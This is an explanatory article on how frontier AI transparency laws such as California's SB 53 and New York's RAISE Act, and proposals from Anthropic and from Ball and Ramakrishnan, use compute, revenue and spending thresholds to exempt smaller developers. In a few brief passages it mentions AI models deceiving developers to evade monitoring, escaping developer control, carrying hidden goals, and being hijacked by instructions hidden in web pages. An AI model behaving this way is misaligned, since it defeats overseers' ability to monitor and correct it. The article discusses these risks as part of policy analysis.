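# Revenue and spending thresholds for exempting smaller developers from frontier AI transparency rules

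## What a threshold decides in a frontier AI transparency law

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish how they manage those models' severe risks. California enacted one, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its amended version in March 2026, and the law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes most of the amendments as aligning the act with California's law.

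Both laws have a scoping threshold, a test that determines which developers or models their duties apply to. A low threshold can require a startup with a dozen employees to write the same documents as Google, while a high one may exempt a company with a dangerous model from disclosing anything to the public.

### The duties

Both laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The laws don't cover harm of any scale from biased hiring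 software or bad medical advice.

The central duty is to publish a safety framework. Under the text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. It must also cover the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) against theft, and the risks of models that the company runs only internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. The state does not write the safety standard. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of an earlier draft, stressed that developers only had to explain whether and how they handle catastrophic risks. The enacted law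 also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks.

The second document is a transparency report, which developers publish with each new model and may include in a system card. It gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. The larger developers also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. These include the theft of model weights that leads to injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days for the report and New York allows 72 hours. Both require disclosure within 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Only California protects whistleblowers, by barring developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a substantial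 danger or a breach of the act. New York's original act had a similar section, but Cooley notes that the 2026 amendments removed it.

These duties come in two tiers, so lawmakers must choose a threshold for each. Every frontier developer must provide the basic transparency report and the incident reports. Only large frontier developers must provide the framework, the risk summaries and, in California, an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns. California's civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, also applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that skips its transparency report breaks the law, but the act sets no fine for it.

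### Why "frontier" needs a test

SB 53 starts from the term "foundation model", meaning a model with broad training data, general outputs and many possible uses. That description fits many systems, including some that a university group could train. The word "frontier" narrows the category but has no settled meaning. Toner and Fist, who summarised workshops on the subject at two Washington think tanks, found two meanings in use. Under the first, a frontier model extends the limit of what AI can do, so the category moves forward every year. Under the second, it is any model above a fixed level of danger, so over time the category fills with models far behind the state of the art.

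A law that did not specify which developers it covers would burden even companies it was never meant to reach. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that some firms would comply unnecessarily out of caution, others would break the rules without knowing it, and the courts would have to settle the remaining questions.

California's legislature stated its goal for the threshold in the opening findings of SB 53. It wanted to alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned and the bill drew on, states the more general principle that obligations should be in proportion to the risk.

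### What a test can measure, and when the answer is known

SB 53 also sets criteria for a good test of which developers it covers. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before they train or deploy a model that the law will cover them, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) adds the most important criterion, that the measure should correlate with the risk or benefit the policy targets, but no available measure does well on all four.

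Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it before training starts. American proposals usually set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, set rules for computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster of the minimum size would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of theoretical capacity. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training on an existing model), so a model can cross the threshold months after its first training run.

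A training-cost threshold measures the same computation in dollars. SB 1047 used the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed it. Developers can therefore tell early whether a model meets the threshold, but the result depends on their own estimate and on a price that changes from year to year.

Measured capability is closer to what lawmakers worry about. Evaluators measure it by testing a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They can do this only after training, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers a serious drawback for any rule about how developers train models. This matters less for a law whose duties apply largely at release. The harder problem is that good benchmarks for general-purpose models are notoriously difficult to build.

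The remaining quantities describe the company and don't directly measure any model. Revenue is what the company takes in over a year. Research spending includes researchers' pay and the cost of their experiments. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and chips. Managers can forecast all three, but the figures are final only when the accounts close at year's end, and a law that uses the previous year's figures adds a delay. For example, if a frontier developer's revenue rises from $200 million in 2026 to $900 million in 2027, it becomes a large developer only in 2028 under a test of $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

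The company measures also differ from one another. A developer that rents cloud computing power may spend heavily on research but have hardly any capital expenditure. A firm that builds data centres for customers has high capital expenditure but little research spending, and may never train a model. This is one reason to use several company measures together, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did in July 2025 when it suggested a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

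### Proxies and their errors

A law uses all these quantities as proxies because it cannot easily measure risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls compute a proxy for capabilities, which are in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that rules based on nested proxies can easily fail to serve their purpose. A direct test of risk would be more precise, since it could exempt a highly capable model that was demonstrably safe. But risk is even harder to measure than capability, and the paper describes rigorous safety evaluation as a science in its infancy.

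Revenue is a proxy for how easily a company can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and only loosely for how dangerous its models are. SB 53 reflects this in its instructions for future updates, under which the term "large frontier developer" is supposed to cover developers that are "well-resourced". A law with both tests therefore uses compute to estimate danger and revenue to estimate a developer's ability to bear the burden of compliance.

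Any proxy will cover some harmless developers (over-inclusion) and miss some risky ones (under-inclusion). In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom criticised the bill on both counts. He objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions whenever a large system performed them. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the Californian report cautioned against tests of developer-level properties, such as the number of employees, because these might also overlook key players. The legislature openly accepted some under-inclusion when it passed SB 53. It acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state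 may then need another law.

The harm from covering a harmless developer or missing a risky one depends on the duties the law imposes. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, to undergo outside audits and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Imposing all that on a harmless startup would have been a serious mistake. SB 53 chiefly requires documents and reports, so the same mistake does less damage. The harm from missing a risky developer is harder to estimate. The public gets no framework to read and the state may get no incident report, and nobody can know in advance what those documents would have revealed.

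### Joining two tests

Lawmakers can combine proxies, and whether they join them with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers. Suppose a law uses two tests, training compute above 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million, and four hypothetical companies train AI models.

| Company | Training compute | Annual revenue | Covered under "and" | Covered under "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, an established AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
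| Birch, a well-funded startup | 3 × 10^26 | $40 million | No | Yes |
| Cedar, a retailer with a small chatbot | 10^24 | $2 billion | No | Yes |
| Dogwood, a small startup | 10^24 | $5 million | No | No |

If a developer must meet both tests to be covered, the law applies only to Alder. That exempts Cedar, whose chatbot is probably harmless, but also Birch, whose model took as much computation as Alder's. If meeting either test is enough, the law applies to all three companies, so it covers Birch but also requires paperwork from Cedar. A law that used only one of the tests would cover Alder and either Birch or Cedar, depending on the test.

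The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match the performance of a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. The second test was meant to keep the law current as better methods let developers get the same capability from less computation. Within a few months, after critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced this alternative with a requirement that the training compute also cost more than $100 million. In its June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relied on that figure to answer the charge that the bill would burden startups.

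At first the new condition would have changed nothing, since a training run of 10^26 FLOP already cost more than $100 million. It would have mattered later, as computing grew cheaper. If *p* is the price of one operation in dollars, a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and 10^8/*p* operations to be covered, so the effective threshold was the larger of the two. They are equal at a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. If the price then fell to a tenth of that, the effective threshold would rise to 10^27, and a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^26 operations without coming under the bill. If the two conditions had been joined by "or" instead of "and", the smaller number would have applied, and the threshold would have stayed at 10^26.

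Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so neither version became law. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) use the same compute figure, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both now use revenue as the second test and require both tests to be met, so the full set of duties falls only on a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

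## Anthropic's proposal: exempt developers below a revenue or spending line

Anthropic published its proposal on 7 July 2025, less than three months before California enacted SB 53. The blog post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), lists six principles for a law that Congress, a state or an international body could adopt. The first principle, on scope, is much looser than the two sums of money it became known for.

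### The text of July 2025

Anthropic wanted transparency rules to cover only the largest developers of the most capable models. To identify frontier models, it suggested combining thresholds for computing power, computing cost, performance in evaluations, annual revenue, and research and development (R&D). It gave no figures at this point and did not explain how a law should combine the thresholds.

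Anthropic then asked for exemptions for smaller developers and invited startups to comment on what the thresholds should be. The dollar figures appear only here, as examples Anthropic had discussed internally. One was annual revenue "on the order of $100 million", and the other was R&D or capital expenditure on the order of $1 billion a year.

Some news reports presented these examples as the proposed thresholds. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, for instance, does this with both sums. Axios, with which Anthropic had shared the announcement, more accurately gave $100 million as an example and mentioned computing power alongside revenue, but it left out the spending figure.

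The mistake matters because a test based only on money would cover companies like Cedar, the hypothetical retailer with a small chatbot, which Anthropic's combined test would presumably leave out. Anthropic never proposed replacing compute with revenue, but it published figures only for revenue and spending, so those were the only tests in the clause that anyone could apply to a real company.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page outline, puts the same idea in a form closer to legislation. It repeats the five measures, again without figures, and exempts "start-ups and very small companies" based on a threshold for either annual revenue or total R&D spending. It does not mention capital expenditure, which appears only among the examples in the blog post.

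The word "either" is ambiguous, and a legislature would have to decide whether a company is exempt if it falls below one line or only if it falls below both. Suppose the lines are $100 million in revenue and $1 billion in R&D, and a startup with no revenue spends $2 billion a year on research. The startup is exempt under the first reading but covered under the second. Anthropic probably meant the second. Otherwise a company with $5 billion in revenue could be exempt by keeping its research budget at $900 million, which is hard to reconcile with an exemption for very small companies.

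### Why Anthropic wanted an exemption

Anthropic's main stated reason for the exemption was to avoid burdening startups, as well as small developers whose models pose little risk to national security and are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It also wanted any law to stay lightweight and flexible so that it wouldn't slow innovation or delay benefits such as drug discovery.

Anthropic offered no evidence for the claims about burden and risk in its half-sentence rationale. It did not estimate what the documents would cost a startup to produce. Its wording on risk could mean that small developers' models are generally low-risk, or only that the law should exempt small developers whose models are low-risk. A revenue cutoff fits the first reading better because it exempts small companies regardless of what their models can do.

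The exemption would affect few small developers. A startup that builds an ordinary chatbot has no frontier model, so thresholds for compute and evaluation results would already exclude it from the rules. The revenue cutoff matters only for a small company that has trained a frontier model, like the hypothetical Birch with its $40 million in revenue. Anthropic's claim of low risk therefore has to hold for companies like Birch. It is least obvious for them because their models meet the thresholds for compute and evaluation results, the measures Anthropic itself chose for identifying the most capable models.

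Anthropic expected little disruption for the companies above the line. It pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted safety frameworks similar to its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages severe risks. A law would make such frameworks compulsory and stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful.

Anthropic also asked for periodic reviews of the thresholds as the technology and the industry changed. It did not say who should do the reviews or how often.

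### What a spending test adds

An AI company can spend enormous sums of investors' money on researchers and computing power to train a model before it has any customers, and it may never have any. A revenue test exempts such a company while it has no sales, even if its model is among the most capable in the world. A spending test can cover the company in the year it trains the model.

The same test can also cover a developer that gives its models away, or a large company that uses them only internally. Revenue would be a poor measure of how much either was investing in the technology, but the research budget would still reflect it.

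In July 2026 Cesar Fernandez, who heads Anthropic's relations with state and local governments in the US, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", referring to $500 million in revenue. Maxwell Zeff, who wrote the article, disagreed. He named Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, which had each raised billions of dollars while earning far less than Anthropic or OpenAI, and thought that a handful of such startups could soon meet the thresholds. Zeff found it easier to defend the argument that any company large enough to develop a powerful model should follow the same rules, because the underlying risks are the same. That argument supports covering well-funded startups, whereas Fernandez's reassurance holds only if they remain exempt.

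A $1 billion spending line still leaves a wide gap in coverage. At 2024 prices, a startup could pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, hire a few hundred researchers and still spend well under $1 billion in the year. If it had no revenue, it would fall below both of Anthropic's lines and be exempt.

Anthropic did not always mention spending in describing its position. When it endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill's focus on large companies, although the law has no spending test. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic restated its federal proposal without any figures, asking for rules that apply only to "established frontier developers". A company with billions of dollars in investment and no product could fall outside that description even if its spending easily exceeded the $1 billion threshold.

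### The version of June 2026

Eleven months after the blog post, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which replaced the loose combination with a definite rule. The framework would cover a developer that meets both of these conditions:

- it develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

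This settles the earlier ambiguity about "either". A developer above the compute threshold is exempt only if its revenue and spending are both at or below their thresholds, so the rules would cover a company with no revenue if it spent above the limit.

| Part of the test | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Part of the combination, no figure | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Computing cost | Part of the combination, no figure | Absent |
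| Evaluation results | Part of the combination, no figure | Absent, but a capability threshold may follow |
| Revenue | About $100 million a year, as an example | More than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation |
| Research spending | About $1 billion a year, as an example | More than $1 billion a year on AI |
| Capital expenditure | About $1 billion a year, as an example | Absent |
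| Review | Periodic | At least once a year, by a government agency |

Anthropic explains only a few of these changes. It says the scope is based on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. That is a reason for having a compute threshold, but Anthropic does not explain why the figure should be 10^25 rather than 10^26, as in the California and New York laws it had supported. It gives a clearer reason for the possible capability threshold, which is that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and a fixed compute threshold would then miss some dangerous models.

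Anthropic gives no reason for raising the revenue figure fivefold. It may have wanted to stay close to existing law, since the new figure matches SB 53 and Anthropic also recommends following that law's definition of catastrophic risk. But SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack publishes, counts gross revenue of every kind, while Anthropic counts only revenue from AI and does not explain that choice either. Anthropic also does not define revenue from AI, which its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary that accompanied the framework, calls "AI-related revenue". Companies and regulators could easily disagree about what to include.

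Anthropic also does not explain why it dropped capital expenditure, which the two-page outline of 2025 had already left out. A firm that builds data centres for customers and trains no models would fail the compute test anyway. The change matters only for a developer that trains large models on its own hardware, earns little from AI and reports less than $1 billion in AI research spending. Whether such a developer exists would depend partly on how much of the cost of its chips counts as research, which Anthropic does not specify.

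A footnote adjusts the revenue threshold for inflation, but the spending threshold has no such adjustment. Read literally, the proposal would keep the revenue threshold constant in real terms while the spending threshold gradually reached smaller companies. With inflation at 3 percent a year, the revenue threshold would rise to about $672 million after ten years. The spending threshold would still be $1 billion, worth about $744 million in starting-year dollars. Anthropic may not have intended this, and the annual review could correct it.

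That review is much more specific than the one Anthropic suggested in 2025. A government agency would re-examine the criteria at least once a year, with input from industry, academia, civil society and other parts of government. Anthropic would also consider letting the agency make rules, with procedural and judicial safeguards to prevent too much discretion.

### How the new rule would sort developers

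On revenue alone, the 2026 rule covers fewer companies than the 2025 proposal. Whether it covers more overall is unclear, because the 2025 proposal had no compute figure. The 2026 rule is easier to compare with SB 53, since both have definite numbers. Four more hypothetical companies, none with affiliates, show where the two differ.

| Company | Training compute | AI revenue | Total revenue | AI research spending | Anthropic's 2026 rule | SB 53 |
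|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm, a startup with no product | 3 × 10^26 | None | None | $1.5 billion | Covered | Basic duties |
| Fir, an industrial group | 3 × 10^26 | $100 million | $50 billion | $700 million | Exempt | All duties |
| Ginkgo, an AI company with mid-sized models | 5 × 10^25 | $800 million | $800 million | $600 million | Covered | No duties |
| Hazel, a growing AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $300 million | $300 million | $600 million | Exempt | Basic duties |

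All four companies would meet at least one of the revenue or spending thresholds that Anthropic gave as examples in 2025. The 2026 rule covers Elm because of its spending and Ginkgo because of the lower compute threshold. It doesn't cover Fir, because most of Fir's revenue comes from outside AI. California would cover Fir based on its total revenue. If revenue is meant to measure a company's ability to pay, it is hard to see why only AI revenue should count. AI revenue makes more sense as a rough sign of how widely people use a company's models.

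Hazel would still have the basic duties under SB 53, but it would have none under Anthropic's framework, which has only one tier.

### Heavier duties for the companies above the line

The two-page 2025 proposal mainly required disclosure. A covered company would publish a safety framework and system cards and certify that it was following the framework. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but the company would first have 30 days to correct the problem.

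By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient", citing mainly the speed of recent progress. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year, including some in every major operating system and browser.

The new framework would still require the published documents, and add a report on overall risk at least every six months. Within six months of enactment, companies would also have to begin regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator. Anthropic wants evaluators to see unredacted risk reports, test the developer's most capable models and publish their own reviews. Developers would have to secure their models against theft and regularly test those defences. These duties require much more than writing down what a company already does, so a mistake about which companies to cover would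 matter more than it would have in 2025.

Anthropic also wants governments to be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, and lists options without choosing one. An agency might act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict access to models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies.

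The threshold would then determine whose models the agency could stop. Hazel trains its models with as much computation as Elm does, but no evaluator would have to examine them, and the agency could not use these powers if they turned out to be dangerous. The government might still have other means. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, which WIRED attributes to an export control directive. Anthropic's framework was meant to offer a more orderly procedure, but only for developers above the line.

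Heavier duties could justify a higher revenue threshold, since a company with $150 million in revenue may find it easier to manage a few documents than a security programme and regular outside evaluations. Anthropic does not make this argument. It also would not explain why the spending threshold stayed at $1 billion while the duties grew.

### Anthropic's position against its own lines

At both dates Anthropic was proposing rules that would apply to itself. At the start of 2025 its annual revenue run rate, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $1 billion. A run rate overstates the previous year's revenue for a fast-growing company, but at that pace Anthropic would have passed the $100 million example in five or six weeks and reached the later $500 million line in six months.

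In June 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and "potentially Meta" as the companies that the new thresholds would capture. The article does not show the basis for this list. The doubt about Meta is understandable on revenue alone, because Meta earns its money mainly from advertising and the share that comes from AI is hard to isolate. The spending test would probably show more quickly whether Meta is covered.

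Anthropic's proposing rules that would apply to itself is some evidence of good faith, but its 2025 proposal would have required little change from it. Anthropic and its largest competitors already published documents much like the one the proposal would have required. The 2026 framework would require more of Anthropic, which would have to open its models and unredacted reports to an evaluator and accept that a government might block a release. Because both proposals cover Anthropic, critics who suspect self-interest have had to look for other evidence of it.

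### The draft bill of October 2026

In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework.

*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks questioned whether 10^25 FLOP still marked the frontier and warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed compute threshold does cover more models each year as computing gets cheaper. But the June rule would cover a startup above 10^25 FLOP only if it also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. If the bill keeps those tests, Sacks's warning applies only to startups with very large revenues or budgets.

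Most other critics thought the bill too weak, and they focused on enforcement. Their complaints also bear on the threshold, because its figures can go out of date, and without some rulemaking power only Congress could change them. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who called the bill's rulemaking provisions "almost nonexistent". *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. In June, by contrast, Anthropic had wanted an agency to review the coverage criteria every year and had been open to giving it rulemaking power.

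The bill would also override some state laws, including, according to Hashim, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If it uses the June thresholds and entirely displaces the state disclosure and incident-reporting rules, a smaller frontier developer like Hazel would go from having basic duties in California to having none. The exemption would then be wider than the one Anthropic praised when it endorsed SB 53.

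On 20 October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, which the company conceded was not precise enough. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, answered four main criticisms in a statement that thezvi reproduced at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The criticisms concerned state laws, the power to block models, the amount of harm that would justify blocking one, and whether the bill took account of that summer's safety incidents. None was about which developers the bill should cover. On 5 November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note for businesses from the law firm Baker Botts, still gave the June figures of $500 million and $1 billion when it described the developers Anthropic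 had in mind.

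## The case for measuring the company instead of the model

Anthropic's main reason for measuring companies was that a law might otherwise burden startups. On the same day, 7 July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), by a policy analyst and a Yale law professor. The paper goes further, arguing that regulation should focus on large developers because many of the risks come from a company's conduct rather than from any single model. If that is right, a law should measure the company even if compliance would cost a startup nothing.

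Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a fact about the company, such as its yearly research spending, should trigger the law, and that the law's duties should then cover everything risky the company does. A legislature can adopt either part of this proposal without the other. SB 53, for example, uses training compute to identify frontier developers but requires the large ones to explain their security and their internal use of models. Several of Ball and Ramakrishnan's arguments support company-wide duties much better than they support a company-based trigger.

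Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered regulating the uses of AI, as bills in at least a dozen states proposed. House Bill 1709 in Texas would have required developers, distributors and business users to write impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs, loans and other services. They thought a small firm might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Rules on use would also come too late for some of the risks that worried them most. If a model learns to deceive people during training, few of its users will be able to tell.

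### A spending line of $1 billion

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted a sample clause for a company-based trigger. It defines the relevant activity as developing or training advanced AI models on extensive and diverse data, with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. The law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on that activity in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offered the clause only as an illustration, and lawmakers could change the sum, count only spending on computing power, or combine the two measures.

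Anthropic's example of a spending threshold was also $1 billion, but it was not limited to spending on AI. Under the Carnegie clause, the law would cover a carmaker with a $5 billion research budget only if more than $1 billion of that budget went to general-purpose AI.

Counting planned spending avoids a delay that affects SB 53's revenue test. A startup that spent $200 million last year and has budgeted $1.5 billion for this year is covered immediately, before it trains the model that the money will pay for. But a regulator would have to find out what a private company plans to spend, and the paper does not explain how.

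The paper never discusses revenue, so readers can only infer why it leaves revenue out. It says that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce and that only five to ten American firms produce them. Spending measures that activity directly, whereas revenue measures what customers pay for afterwards. Revenue may also come from another business altogether, a point that Out of Control's *More on SB 53* raises about the company-wide revenue in California's test.

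Ball gave a clearer reason a few months later in *Be It Enacted*, a federal proposal he published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, soon after California enacted SB 53. His example was Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and intends to release no product until it has built superintelligence. He thought the public had an obvious interest in knowing how such a company handles the risks, but a revenue test would not cover the company.

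Ball also had a practical reason. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of their September 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ball argues that companies track research spending accurately because it is tax-deductible, and that they tend to overstate it. That would offset the temptation to understate spending to escape a safety law. The tax incentive is weaker for a startup with no taxable profit, which gains little from a deduction in the year it spends the money. And since companies can deduct research in any field, a conglomerate would still have to work out how much of its total was for frontier AI.

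### Ball's draft statute

The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), the full draft statute, keeps the sample clause's $1 billion threshold but applies it to total spending over the preceding 36 months, on a rolling basis and with affiliates included. That averages about $333 million a year, a third of the Carnegie figure. A lab that spent $300 million, $400 million and $500 million in three successive years would have to publish a safety framework, even though it never spent close to $1 billion in a single year.

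Ball dropped planned spending from the threshold. A newly covered developer would have to publish its framework within 120 days of the date when its audited financial statements first show that it has crossed it. Regulators can check audited accounts far more easily than plans, but they have to wait for them. A startup that raised $3 billion and spent it within a year could finish training its model before the law required anything of it.

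He defined the relevant spending as expenditure, under standard American accounting rules, that goes mostly to frontier AI research. This includes data, staff and contracted services but excludes general overhead. He did not mention chips or data centres. A developer that rents computing power could presumably count the bill as a contracted service, but one that owns its hardware would need to know how much of the cost to include, and when. For companies whose largest expense is computing, the answer could determine whether they exceed the threshold.

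Ball proposed a different threshold for model specifications, which describe how a model should behave. Developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year, would have to publish one if minors might foreseeably use their products. Developers of language models designed mainly for children would have to do so at any size. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, would probably meet the user threshold but spend too little to meet the other one. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily but has no product whose behaviour it could describe to the public. Ball wanted to avoid requiring documents that make no sense for a particular business, and a single measure of size cannot prevent that.

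### Risks that come from conduct

Ball and Ramakrishnan's central argument is that some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than from the features of its model. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety-critical systems, or secretly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures. Regulating dangerous algorithms directly would require lawmakers to describe them in advance, and the description might give secrets away.

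Other risks arise when a company uses several models together or uses one internally. A developer might have a highly capable autonomous agent that knows nothing confidential about biological weapons and a much weaker model that does. Each might look acceptable when tested alone, even though the combination is dangerous. A developer might also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan saw no reason to assume that such a system is safer than one large model just because each component took less computation to train. If a company uses a model with hidden, unwanted goals to build its next model or monitor its own security, the damage will go well beyond the first model.

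Most of these examples concern what the law should require of the companies it covers. A law with a compute trigger can impose the same requirements, as SB 53 partly does. The example of a system made of many small models is a better argument for changing the trigger. If a company trained each of its models with 10^25 operations, SB 53 would not apply to it, however many models it ran together. A spending threshold would cover the company if its research budget were large enough. But the paper names no such company, and a developer with a budget above $1 billion has probably also trained at least one very large model.

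Ball raised internal use again in June 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He expected developers to make more and more of their most consequential decisions before any public release, especially decisions about using AI to improve AI. Rules that take effect at release would miss those decisions. This is a good objection to relying on SB 53's transparency reports, which accompany new models, but it doesn't apply to the law's compute trigger, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins a large enough training run. Ball also had a new stake in the subject by then, since he was about to lead a policy team at OpenAI, which any of these thresholds would cover.

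### What counts as a new model

If a law requires a disclosure with every new model, someone has to decide when a model is new. Developers often build a system by fine-tuning an existing model, combining several, or adding scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and carry out longer tasks. A strict definition of a new model would require a report after every minor adjustment, but a looser one could miss a change that made the system much more dangerous, because nobody knows in advance which technical changes will matter.

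Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies instead report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they find, and on the tests they use. Between reports, a company would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capabilities or create a substantial risk of severe harm. It would not matter whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a product.

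This removes one definition but adds another, since a company and its regulator can disagree about which decisions are major. The paper accepts that measuring new capabilities would remain hard, but argues that disputes over this are preferable to disputes over where one model ends and the next begins. Ball's own statute only partly avoided the older problem. It left the first decision to the developer, which had to explain how it determines that a model is "substantially modified" and needs new tests, and it allowed the Federal Trade Commission to define the term further.

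Ball and Ramakrishnan also objected to laws that apply only once a model shows a dangerous capability, because such laws would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities or not to report them. The public currently depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. Researchers also disagree about which behaviour in an experiment warns of real danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted regulation to help settle such questions, so they thought it unwise to make coverage depend on the answers. Under a spending threshold, a company cannot escape the law by testing its models less.

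### Banks, insurers and drugs

American law often regulates banks and insurers as companies, with requirements that depend on features such as size, but it regulates medicines largely product by product. Ball and Ramakrishnan attributed the difference to how the risks develop. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Once a drug has left the factory, nothing the manufacturer does later normally makes it riskier. The process of developing drugs also changes little from year to year.

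They thought frontier AI was much closer to banking. Hundreds of millions of people may use one system while attackers keep finding new ways around its safeguards, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read. An attack on it could disrupt businesses throughout the economy even if the model could not help anyone build a weapon. No test before release can therefore settle whether the system is safe, and the developer has to keep monitoring it.

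The comparison with banks is most convincing for widely used systems that the developer runs on its own servers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies that it cannot monitor or withdraw, so the model is more like a drug that has already shipped. The comparison also gives limited support to a research-spending test, because the harm from a large bank's failure depends partly on how many people rely on the bank. For an AI company, the number of users or the revenue from AI would measure that reliance better than the research budget. The harm from biological weapons may not depend on the number of users, since a single malicious user may be enough to cause it.

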